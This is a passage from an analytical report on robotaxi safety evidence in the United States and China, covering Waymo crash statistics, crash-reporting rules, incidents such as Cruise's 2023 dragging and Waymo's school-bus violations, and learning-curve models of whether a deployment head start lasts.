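Insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles were 88% lower for property damage and 92% lower for injuries than for human drivers in general. They were still 86% and 90% lower than for people driving the newest models, so the age of human-driven cars explains little of the difference.

Empty cars also make Waymo's injury record look better, because they have no occupants to injure. About half of Waymo's cars in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that, among more severe crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those with human-driven cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that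 its reduction in airbag deployments is as large as its reduction in injuries. That seems a good answer on crash rates, though empty cars still make each crash look milder.

Jang's study also covers other American companies, because it compares kinds of crashes and does not need mileage data. For every 100 severe rear-end crashes in which someone hit a driverless car from behind, there were 12 in which the driverless car hit the vehicle in front. For human drivers the two numbers are equal by construction. Without Waymo, the dominant company in the data, the figure is 14, with an interval from 0 to 45. Other companies' cars therefore seem to share Waymo's tendency not to hit the car ahead, but the method does not measure whether they crash more or less often overall.

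### Whether the crash rate fell as the miles grew

If driving makes cars safer, Waymo's crash rate should have fallen as its mileage rose. The table lists its published results by mileage. The figures for 22 million miles are from Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*, and the one for 57 million is from eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo itself reported the results for 171 million miles and, in Waymo (2026), for 220 million.

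| Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Fewer airbag crashes | Fewer serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 80% | | |
| 22 million | 73% | 84% | |
| 57 million | | | 85% |
| 171 million | 82% | 83% | 92% |
| 220 million | 82% | 82% | 94% |
| 271 million | 82% | 82% | 95% |

Between the first row and the last, Waymo's miles doubled more than five times, and its injury crash rate fell from 20% to 18% of the human rate. That is a fall of about 2% per doubling, and small changes in method between the studies could account for all of it.

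The serious-injury column looks better. The percentages imply about three such crashes by both 171 million and 271 million miles, so Waymo seems to have had none in the latest 100 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 21. But at its earlier rate, Waymo would have expected fewer than two and had about a one-in-six chance of having none. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this column until it gets the police report, so the count for the latest quarters may rise.

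These totals are cumulative, which hides recent change. Teoh and colleagues report each year separately, which provides the best evidence for premise 3. Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. The rate fell by 37% in Phoenix, where Waymo's mileage more than tripled, and by 42% in San Francisco, where its mileage grew fivefold. However, the 2023 figure is based on only 16 crashes, and chance could produce a drop of this size.

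*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looks for a trend across companies by dividing recorded incidents by the autonomous miles that companies drove in California from December 2020 to November 2024. The rate fell, but not significantly (p = 0.274), and some of the incidents happened outside California, so the study provides little evidence for or against an improvement in safety.

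Waymo could still have been learning despite the flat line, because it expanded from the Phoenix suburbs to harder streets in San Francisco and elsewhere during these years. Teoh and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that Waymo has maintained its level of safety while expanding. Waymo's benchmark adjusts for location, which should remove part of this effect, but it doesn't account for the time of day or for how unfamiliar a city is to the software.

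Waymo reached roughly its present injury rate before it had a large fleet, using test drivers, simulation and a few million driverless miles. A later developer might therefore need a permissive regulator only for the first few million driverless miles to reach a similar rate.

### What Chinese companies disclose

Chinese companies publish almost nothing that an outsider could use for such a calculation. On its safety page, *People want safer, accident-free urban mobility*, Apollo Go claims 300 million kilometres (186 million miles) "of safe autonomous driving" but gives no number of crashes, crash rate or definition of "safe". Fortune reported in 2025 that Apollo Go had covered over 200 million kilometres "without a single major casualty", also without defining the term.

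If a major casualty means at least one death, RAND's formula gives 74% confidence over 124 million miles that Apollo Go is no deadlier than American drivers. That is respectable but well short of the usual 95%. The distance also includes driving with a safety driver on board, and the right comparison would be with human drivers in Wuhan and Apollo Go's other cities, whose death rate may be quite different.

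Waymo reports one airbag deployment per 20 million miles (0.05 per million), a clearly defined figure that counts only airbags in the Waymo car itself. When Waymo counts airbags in any vehicle in the crash, the rate is one per 3.4 million miles (0.29 per million). Comparisons with Apollo Go sometimes set the first figure against Apollo Go's one deployment per 6.2 million miles, which makes Waymo look three times as safe.

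Apollo Go's safety page doesn't give or define the 6.2 million figure. Waymo is about three times better if the figure counts airbag deployments in Apollo Go's own cars, but Apollo Go is nearly twice as good if it counts deployments in any vehicle in the crash. The comparison also depends on whether the miles include supervised driving and how hard a collision has to be to set off the airbags in each model. Until Baidu explains how it counts, the two numbers can't support a ranking.

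Chinese officials receive crash data directly and may know quite well how safe these cars are. American data is less secret than China's, but still incomplete. American companies must report their crashes but not their miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Outsiders can therefore read about Tesla's and Zoox's crashes but can't calculate their crash rates. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) attributes the lack of a common yardstick to inconsistent reporting.

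### Miles between interventions

With so few crash rates available, people often compare companies by the average distance their cars drive before a human has to take over. California collects this data from companies that test there. The measure is easy to understand, but it is a poor measure of safety.

Whether an intervention happens depends on the supervisor's judgement. If two companies have identical software, but one tells its safety drivers to take over whenever they feel unsure and the other tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, the first will report many more interventions, although its practice is safer. A company can also report fewer interventions by testing on easy roads. Nobody counts how often human drivers would have needed rescuing, so intervention figures can't show whether a car drives better than a person.

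Better software may even make the count of interventions less reliable. IIHS warns that people who supervise a partly automated car get bored and come to trust the car too much. A safety driver who has seen nothing go wrong for weeks may fail to step in when needed, and the statistics record a missed intervention the same way as a drive that needed none.

Counting interventions no longer works as a measure once the car has no driver and any help comes from remote staff. Smith once sat in an Apollo Go car that was stuck between two merging streams of traffic until, he suspects, a remote driver got it out. A safety driver's help would have counted as an intervention, but remote help may not appear in any count. Smith also notes that a few rides can show that a system is unsafe but never that it is safe, and the same limit applies to a video of a flawless trip.

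*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes data that companies file to satisfy regulators, incident reports, and studies that divide outcomes by exposure. It finds that only the studies give strong evidence for a comparison. Intervention counts are data that companies file to satisfy regulators.

### What undisclosed miles can prove

A company that publishes no crash data can still learn from its crashes. Baidu's engineers presumably know about everything that went wrong on Apollo Go trips, and the cars may be much safer as a result. But insurers, foreign regulators and passengers have to decide without that information whether to trust the cars.

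In an insurance study, Jang used 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities to calculate how much weight an insurer should give a city's own record rather than the average for all four. That weight was between 12% and 46%, so even with Waymo's unusually open data, an insurer should still rely mostly on the average. If a company publishes no record, insurers have no such average and would have to start from data on human drivers or the company's private assurances.

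The public evidence also can't show whether China's larger deployments have made its robotaxis safer than America's. When Waymo gave 50,000 rides a week, Philip Koopman, an American specialist in driverless-car safety, wrote in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it might need 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average driver. Waymo now gives ten times as many rides, which cuts that to about two years, and anyone can check its progress because it publishes its miles. To do the same for Apollo Go, a foreign regulator would first have to obtain the number of crashes by severity, the miles by city, and a record of which miles had a human at the controls, either in the car or remotely from Wuhan.

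## What regulators and companies do after an incident

A robotaxi company learns from its mistakes only if it notices them, reports them honestly and removes the cause. American companies and regulators explain incidents in public more often than Chinese ones do. But Waymo's best-explained fix, for cars that illegally passed school buses, did not stop the violations. Chinese regulators reportedly halted new permits nationwide after one company's failure in 2026. They resumed issuing them about three months later without publishing what had gone wrong.

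Six steps lead from an incident to safer cars:

1. Find: the company, the police or a bystander notices that something went wrong.
2. Report: the company gives regulators a prompt and complete account.
3. Explain: investigators establish the cause.
4. Fix: the company removes the cause, which may lie in its software, its equipment or its staff's procedures.
5. Check: someone looks afterwards at whether the problem has stopped.
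6. Share: rivals, cities and the public learn the cause and the remedy.

One company can become safer without disclosing its crashes to others, but a country needs that disclosure for its whole industry to become safer. Baidu and Pony.ai compete with each other, as Waymo and Tesla do, and none of them can learn from a crash that another keeps secret.

### The American crash-reporting order

Since 2021, NHTSA has ordered companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. A company has five days to report a driverless car's crash if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag went off, or a vehicle needed towing. It reports lesser crashes once a month. The deadline runs from when the company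 hears of the crash, even if it hears from a news story or a lawsuit and has not confirmed the facts. A company can be fined up to $27,874 a day for late or false reports, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 amendment loosened the order, which had given companies one day to report a death (FleetOwner, *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations*, 2025). NHTSA also introduced a damage threshold for minor crashes, usually $1,000, and stopped asking for monthly reports from companies with nothing to report (NHTSA, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*). Consumer Reports (2025) objected that the amendment dropped some reports and did little about underreporting.

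The four extra days probably matter little, because the car's recordings will still be available. The damage threshold may matter more. The IIHS researchers found that most Level 4 crashes are too minor for people to report to the police. Small crashes are also the only kind common enough to show a trend within a few months.

The order helps less with the later steps. A company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential the software version, whether the car was inside its operating area, and the written narrative of the crash, all of which a rival would need to work out the cause. Mondaq reports that NHTSA may use a planned permanent rule to collect fleet sizes and miles driven, which would let outsiders calculate crash rates. A bill described in *Rep. Mullin Proposes Bill to Help Evaluate Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, would also require more safety data.

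The order's biggest gap is that it covers only crashes, which it defines as physical impacts. If a robotaxi drives past a school bus while children are boarding, or blocks a street for an hour, the company doesn't have to report it unless there is an impact. NHTSA can investigate such incidents, but it has to hear about them some other way.

### Cruise

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car struck her, and its software classified the collision as a side impact rather than a frontal one. The car then pulled forward about 20 feet, dragging her, as Cruise later acknowledged.

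Cruise had video of the whole event and meant to play it to regulators. In some meetings a poor connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, according to Fortune (2024). Reporters saw an incomplete version of the video. According to the engineer Luu's detailed notes on the later investigation, the California DMV said Cruise showed it only part of the accident and did not disclose that the car had moved again. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, and the CPUC suspended its permit as well.

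Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for Cruise and GM, found no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024). It did criticize Cruise's "passive, nontransparent approach" to disclosure. IoT World Today reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed to pay $500,000.

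So Cruise found the incident at once but reported it badly. It did better afterward, recalling its software in November 2023 to change how the cars behave after a collision. It also attached the full Quinn Emanuel report to a public filing (Cruise, 2024), which gave rivals an unusually detailed account of the failure. But nobody could check the fix in normal service, because Cruise never restarted its driverless taxis. GM stopped funding them in December 2024, 14 months after the crash. GM cited cost and competition, so the lost permits were probably only part of the reason.

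California stopped only Cruise. Waymo meanwhile kept driving in the same city and grew quickly. This kind of enforcement rewards the company with the better record, but it also wastes experience, since most of what Cruise had learned about running a driverless taxi service fell out of use.

A more recent case suggests that honest reporting protects a company. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the formal report five days later (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA opened an investigation, and Waymo kept operating. The comparison is only suggestive because the woman in San Francisco suffered far worse injuries.

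### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

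The first known case came on 22 September, soon after most of the fleet had received the release. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The whole process took only eight weeks. No regulator had to approve the fix, or the earlier update that introduced the fault. This freedom lets American companies use what they learn sooner, but it also lets them send a new mistake to a whole fleet within weeks.

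Waymo's monitoring detected the first case, but much of the other evidence came from outside the company. The federal inquiry of October 2025 followed a video from Atlanta, and some of Austin's school buses have cameras that film cars passing illegally. When it opened the inquiry, NHTSA (2025) reasoned that earlier similar incidents were very likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

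Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 cars on 10 December over a software defect that led to illegal passing of school buses. The cars already had the new software, so the recall was only a legal notice of the defect and its remedy. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Texas officials had asked it to suspend service in school districts, but Waymo refused, saying its fix was good enough (Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

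The violations continued after the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes one on 12 January in Austin. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Its software then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The recall had corrected the prediction software, but in this case the remote assistant made the mistake.

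On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school bus safety violations it had identified came after the fix. School officials have documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

NHTSA's statement that most of the violations it counted came after the fix may sound worse than it is. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and nearly a year passed between the fix and the new inquiry. Leaving out the summer holidays, about four-fifths of the violations would have come after the fix if the monthly rate had not changed. If the true share is only slightly above half, the fix made violations less frequent but did not end them. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a Bot Mutiny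 blog post on the filing, points out that outsiders can't tell because NHTSA treats the total as confidential. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, but schools were closed for part of that time.

This is still the most complete of the American cases. Zoox or Tesla can read what caused the original fault and test its own cars for it. The weak step was checking the fix, because NHTSA took almost a year after it to open an inquiry into whether it had worked, and the cars kept driving past schools during that time.

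### Stalled cars in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco (Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025)). Waymo's cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but some send a remote assistant a request to confirm before they cross. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. So many requests arrived at once that staff could not answer them quickly, and waiting cars blocked the streets (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)).

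Waymo had its cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It explained the cause within three days. It promised an update that would let the cars cross dark junctions more decisively, better emergency procedures, and new training for firefighters and police (Smart Cities Dive (2025)). Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

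The next big jam had a different cause. On 4 July 2026, several Waymos sat in holiday traffic until their batteries died, and tow trucks had to remove them (KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026)). In May, seven others had driven between cones into closed freeway lanes, and Waymo then temporarily restricted its cars' use of freeways, according to *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026) by GrowSF, a local advocacy group. Waymo may well have fixed each cause properly, but if it fixes them one at a time, its cars can keep blocking streets for new reasons.

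The remote assistants were the weak point in both the power cut and the January school bus case. Another hundred million miles of driving data would not have put more staff on duty during the blackout or led the remote assistant in Michigan to answer correctly. Some of the safety that companies gain from deployment comes from better staffing and procedures, which data scaling laws don't measure.

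California had tightened its rules before the July jam. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds, provide two-way voice contact in every car, and keep cars out of an area when emergency services ask. Rules that the DMV approved in April also let police cite the company for a car's traffic violations (Zhou 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*). The July rules had little time to help because the jam came three days after they took effect, and a hotline does not solve the problem of drained batteries.

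San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has little power over the cars and asked the state for stricter rules (KQED, *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*). On 28 July he joined Congressman Kevin Mullin to present a federal bill (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*). The bill largely copies California's rules and would give companies two minutes to obey a request to keep cars out of an area. It would also create a formal process for officials to issue such requests (Rep. Kevin Mullin's office). The California legislature passed its own bill, SB 1246, which sets standards for remote operation, and sent it to the governor (Sen. Dave Cortese's office, *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). The hotlines and keep-out requests help firefighters deal with stuck cars, but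 they do not provide the proof of readiness that Koopman wanted.

### Xiaomi and Hello

China's best-documented recent case involved a customer's car. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 was driving at 116 km/h on an expressway in Anhui with driver assistance on. The system warned the driver as the car approached roadworks, and the driver took over. A few seconds after the warning, the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and three people died. Xiaomi published this sequence of events three days later.

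The government's response applied to every carmaker. In April the industry ministry told companies to stop exaggerating driver assistance in advertisements and to stop using customers to test unfinished features. In September Xiaomi recalled nearly 117,000 SU7s for a software update, because their highway assistance might not recognize or warn of unusual dangers in time. The mandatory Level 2 standard that starts in January 2027 tightens the rules further. The rule requiring carmakers to get approval for software updates dates from February 2025, before the crash, but the crash probably made it harder to relax.

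The Xiaomi case went through the first four steps in public, which no Chinese robotaxi case has done. One likely reason is that Xiaomi had to tell customers about a defect in cars they had bought, whereas a robotaxi company owns or controls its fleet and can repair it without telling anyone but officials.

Hello, a Shanghai bike-sharing company, moved into driverless cars in 2025 and began a trial in Zhuzhou, Hunan province, that August. In November one of its cars hit something and did not stop at once. On 6 December another ran over two pedestrians at a crossing, trapping one underneath, and both needed intensive care. The city suspended Hello's service, and an official on the city's hotline could not say when it would restart. Consumer Daily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) lists both collisions. If Hello and the city had treated the first as a warning, they might have paused the trial before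 the second.

The only public account of the cause comes from one unnamed person, who told The Wire China that the road was wet from cleaning, that the car could not stop, and that Hello had launched too quickly. Hello had bought its vehicles from Apollo Go, but according to the same person it lacked the data and operating experience to run them safely. A newcomer can buy a mature car much more easily than it can acquire the skill to run a fleet. Hello, which did not comment, was the only company that had to stop operating.

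### The Wuhan outage and the permit freeze

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 Apollo Go cars stopped in the streets of Wuhan. The police said a system fault was the likely cause and nobody was hurt. One passenger pressed the emergency button several times and was cut off each time, then called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered (凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)). Another got through in seconds, and an agent blamed a network failure. The Korean newspaper ETNews (2026) mentioned reports of rear-end collisions.

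Baidu stopped its Apollo Go service in Wuhan the next day. On 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation and the repairs. On 18 August Apollo Go changed the risk notice in its app. The notice describes the technology as still in testing and lists network failures, hacking and power cuts as known risks, which passengers accept by ordering a car. By early September Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or the details of its repairs, according to Consumer Daily.

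Most of what is known about the national response comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg, citing people who were not authorized to speak, reported in April that three ministries had met officials from the robotaxi cities and that regulators had then suspended new Level 4 permits, which prevented companies from adding cars, starting new tests or entering new cities (The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*). Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze but reported that authorities had ordered local governments to inspect their own road tests (The Standard). Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

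Bloomberg's sources also said that the review ended in late June and that permitting had resumed in some cities by July. Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause of the outage by then (The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026)). Public announcements support the sources' account of the restart. On 21 July the driving-software company Momenta announced a permit to test robotaxis in Shenzhen (Internet Info Agency's *Momenta Robotaxi Secures Shenzhen Road Testing Permit* (2026)). By late October the carmaker Xpeng had a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou (China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026)).

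Apollo Go returned to Wuhan in stages. Residents filmed its cars from early July, some with safety drivers, and customers could order rides in three outer districts by 3 August. Service was patchy, and in one of those districts customers waited a long time without getting a car.

The outage was easy to find, and Baidu could not have hidden it because the cars stopped suddenly. Baidu presumably explained it to officials and fixed it. Of the measures taken in these cases, only the review made every company check itself for another company's fault. That could spread lessons better than an American recall notice, which rivals are free to ignore. But without a published cause, outsiders can't tell whether the companies checked for the right thing, or whether Baidu's repair would hold up in another failure of the same kind.

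### News of accidents in China

The New York Times, like The Economist, has reported censorship of accident news in China, writing in June 2024 that censors were limiting online discussion of crashes and safety incidents to contain public fear. Neither report gives the number of accidents affected.

The 2025 and 2026 cases suggest that censorship is incomplete, because a large failure on a public street is hard to suppress. Footage from Zhuzhou spread online, and a hospital confirmed the injuries to local media. Police in Wuhan issued a notice, passengers described the outage to reporters, and Consumer Daily criticized Baidu for its silence five months later. In both cases, however, the cause was not made public.

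These cases are not evidence about smaller incidents, because outsiders can't count accidents that were successfully censored. If censors mainly remove reports of minor crashes, people outside the company lose the information they need to judge whether its cars are improving. Baidu's engineers would still have their own logs, so censorship harms outside checking and sharing much more than it harms Baidu's learning. It may also reduce the pressure to fix problems quickly.

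### What each incident cost

| Incident | Who had to stop | Time lost | What became public | Did the fix hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | Cruise | 14 months, then closure | Full investigation report, after an incomplete first account | Never tested in driverless service |
| Waymo and school buses, from September 2025 | Nobody | None | Cause, dates and remedy, but not the total number of violations | No, though violations may have become rarer |
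| Waymo's stalled cars, December 2025 and July 2026 | Waymo, briefly | About a day in December | Waymo's explanations | Unclear; the second jam had a new cause |
| Xiaomi, March 2025 | Nobody, but all carmakers got stricter rules | None | Timeline of the crash and a recall notice | Unknown |
| Hello, December 2025 | Hello, in Zhuzhou | No restart date given | Video and injuries, no official cause | Unknown |
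| Wuhan, March 2026 | Baidu in Wuhan; new permits for every company | About four months in Wuhan, about three for permits | Police notice, no confirmed cause | Unknown |

The severity of an incident does not explain the response well. An outage in Wuhan, in which police reported no injuries, halted expansion for the whole industry, while a crash that put two people in intensive care stopped one company in one city. The number of cars involved and the size of the jam probably mattered more to Chinese officials than the harm. In the United States, regulators were harshest with the company that had concealed information.

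The two approaches also give companies different incentives. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 3.9% on news of the freeze. Shares of Pony.ai and WeRide fell by about 2%, although neither company had caused the outage. A Chinese company that spends heavily on safety can still lose months to a freeze caused by a rival that spends less. In California, Waymo gained customers when Cruise lost its permits. American enforcement therefore gives companies a stronger reason to be the safest, while Chinese enforcement gives them a stronger reason to worry about the least safe company. To act on that worry, Pony.ai would have needed to know what went wrong at Baidu.

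### Whether a regime that freezes is faster in the end

Whether accidents delay companies more than advance approval does, as critics of permissive rules argue, depends on how long freezes last and how often they happen. Bloomberg's sources described two freezes in China, one lasting several months from late 2024, after taxi drivers' protests in Wuhan, and one lasting about three months in 2026. If both lasted three months, companies lost about three months a year over two years. At that rate, they would take four years to lose as much time as they would to a year-long approval process.

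Baidu's rivals probably lost even less than three months. Pony.ai had about 1,160 robotaxis at the end of 2025, and its fleet more than doubled in the next nine months, which included the freeze. The company may have obtained permits beforehand, put some cars where the freeze did not apply, or caught up quickly in the summer. Baidu lost more because Wuhan was its largest driverless service.

On this evidence, a country that occasionally freezes permits can still deploy faster than one with slow approvals. But China is a poor test of this, because its companies face both freezes and advance approval at every stage. American companies faced neither in Texas, where Waymo lost no service time over its school bus violations. Texas's entry rules, combined with enforcement against one company at a time, have so far been the looser approach, which favors faster deployment.

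A much worse accident could change this calculation. No robotaxi in either country has yet killed several passengers in a single crash, and both Chinese freezes followed far less serious events. If such a crash led to an 18-month halt in China once every five years, it would add an average of 3.6 months a year. Together with the shorter freezes, that would leave companies there unable to expand for more than half the time. An American state could also halt every company after such a crash, but a nationwide halt would require a federal decision or many states acting together.

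A freeze also affects what kind of experience a company gathers afterwards. Baidu's cars returned first to Wuhan's suburbs, where the roads are simpler and traffic is lighter, and stayed out of the centre. Baidu's mileage in the city can recover fairly quickly, but for now those miles include fewer of the difficult situations its engineers would learn most from.

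## When a head start lasts

A head start in driving experience shrinks once the follower can deploy too, unless the leader keeps growing faster. On a typical learning curve, a company with five times its rival's miles loses most of its edge within four years if both then drive the same distance each year. Studies of chip and aircraft factories suggest that the edge may fade even sooner, because companies pick up some of each other's knowledge and forget some of their own. China and the United States have advantages that could last, such as cheap cars and closed home markets, but loose deployment rules created few of them.

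### Cumulative and compounding gains

A learning curve relates cost or error to experience:

y = a × x^(−b)

Here x is cumulative output (miles driven, for a robotaxi company), y is the cost or error rate, a is the value of y after the first unit, and b sets how steeply y falls. Each doubling of x multiplies y by 2^(−b). If each doubling cuts y by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32.

Suppose the leader has driven 100 million miles and the follower 20 million, and each adds 50 million a year. If both are on the same curve, the follower's error is (leader's miles ÷ follower's miles)^0.32 times the leader's. At the start this is 5^0.32, or about 1.7. Four years later the totals are 300 million and 220 million. The leader is still 80 million miles ahead, but the follower's error is only about 1.1 times the leader's.

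The gain in this example is cumulative, because the follower learns as much from its miles as the leader did from its own. Premise 4 requires a compounding gain, where experience also helps a company gain more experience faster. That could happen if better cars attract more riders and investors, who pay for more cars, or if the service becomes more useful as more people use it, as a telephone network does.

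If both companies double their mileage every year, the follower's error rate stays 1.7 times the leader's. If the leader's mileage doubles every year while the follower's grows by half, the ratio of their error rates rises to 2.4 in four years.

The difference between two companies' crash rates can shrink even if the ratio stays constant. Suppose the leader starts with 1 crash per million miles and the follower with 1.67. After four doublings they have 0.41 and 0.69, so the difference has fallen from 0.67 crashes to 0.28. The ratio would matter to an insurer comparing the two companies, but passengers would notice the difference less and less. NVIDIA's curve for driving data also has a floor that no amount of data removes, which makes the ratio shrink too.

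A 20% gain per doubling is typical of chip factories but may be far too high for road safety. Waymo's injury crash rate, relative to that of human drivers, fell by only about 2% with each doubling of miles driven. At that pace, a follower with a fifth of the leader's miles would have a crash rate just 5% higher than the leader's.

### What chipmakers learned from each other

In the 1980s many Americans worried about Japanese memory chips for much the same reason that some now worry about Chinese robotaxis. They thought government support had let Japanese companies move down the learning curve first, and that an early lead in one generation of chips would carry over to all later ones.

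Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, tested this with quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of memory chips. Early in a chip's life, a factory may throw away 90% of its output, but with practice that share can fall below 10%. Irwin and Klenow had no data on companies' costs, so they inferred them from market prices, market shares and estimates of how buyers respond to price.

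Costs fell by about 20% on average each time a company's experience doubled. To find out whose production counted as experience, Irwin and Klenow used this formula:

experience = own output + α × output of other companies in the same country + γ × output of companies abroad

If α and γ were both 0, companies would learn only from their own production. If both were 1, they would learn as much from a rival's chip as from their own. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, so a company learned about a third as much from a rival's chip as from one of its own, and it made no clear difference whether the rival was in the same country. The rest of the world usually made more than three times as many chips as any single company, so each company gained more experience in total from others' production than from its own.

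In the robotaxi example, with a spillover value of 0.3, the follower starts with 20 + 0.3 × 100 = 50 million miles' worth of experience and the leader with 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 106 million. The follower's error is then 1.3 times the leader's instead of 1.7. Even if the leader drove a thousand times as far as the follower, spillovers would limit the follower's error to about 1.5 times the leader's.

Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of chips helped much with the next in only two of seven cases. When one new generation came out, seven companies without experience entered the market and five others left. A generation lasted three to five years, so they concluded that any gains from promoting the industry might be short-lived. They also found that Japanese companies learned no faster than others.

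The 0.3 is only an illustration for robotaxis. Irwin and Klenow could not tell how the knowledge spread. It may have spread through job changes or through joint ventures that companies chose to enter. If joint ventures mattered, a robotaxi company that refuses to cooperate might leak less. Memory chips are also a standard product, while each robotaxi company builds its own driving software.

Experience also doesn't turn into skill by itself. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve in chip factories, where the share of working chips rises over time, to deliberate efforts to improve production rather than to volume. It also finds that a company loses some knowledge when it moves a new process out of the plant that developed it. Hello's accidents with cars it had bought from Apollo Go suggest that operating skill spreads more slowly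 than technology, which helps the leader.

### Companies also forget

Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, studied Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar airliner. The labour needed for each plane fell as Lockheed gained experience, then rose after production slowed. Benkard estimated that Lockheed lost roughly 40% of its stock of experience each year, and that experience with one version of the plane only partly carried over to the next.

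The table applies these findings to the robotaxi example, in which the leader starts with 100 million miles and the follower with 20 million. It gives the follower's error as a multiple of the leader's.

| Assumption | Start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each adds 50 million miles a year | 1.67 | 1.28 | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Same, and each learns 30% as much from the other's miles as from its own | 1.27 | 1.14 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
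| Same as the first row, but experience fades by 40% a year | 1.67 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Both double their total every year | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Leader doubles, follower grows by half | 1.67 | 1.84 | 2.01 | 2.42 |

Forgetting hurts the leader more because most of its lead consists of old miles. With forgetting, the leader's edge falls to 1.10 in two years instead of four.

A robotaxi company probably loses less of its experience than Lockheed did, because it keeps its driving logs and trained models when engineers leave, although old logs lose some value when the company changes its sensors or the city changes its streets. The experience of remote assistants, depot crews and the people who deal with the police is easier to lose, as it was with Lockheed's workers. At Benkard's rate, such a team would lose about 15% of its experience during a four-month stop like Baidu's in Wuhan,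 and would also miss what it would have learned in that time.

### When customer data protects a company

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models the "flywheel" with two companies that compete for the same customers over many periods. Each company's product has a basic value, and learning from past customers adds to it up to some maximum. When a company pools its customers' data to improve its product for everyone, winning one period gives it a growing advantage, and it wins every later period. This is the strongest theoretical support for premise 4.

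But the leader does not always win in the first place. Suppose both products have a basic value of 10, learning can add 5 to the leader's, and the follower has a better algorithm that can eventually add 7. Once both have learned all they can, the follower's product is worth 17 and the leader's 15, so the follower wins from then on. If a company values next period's profit at 90% of this period's, that position is worth (17 − 15) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 20 to the follower, which gives it a reason to sell below cost until it gets there. The leader also has a reason to cut prices, and the outcome depends on how much each stands to gain.

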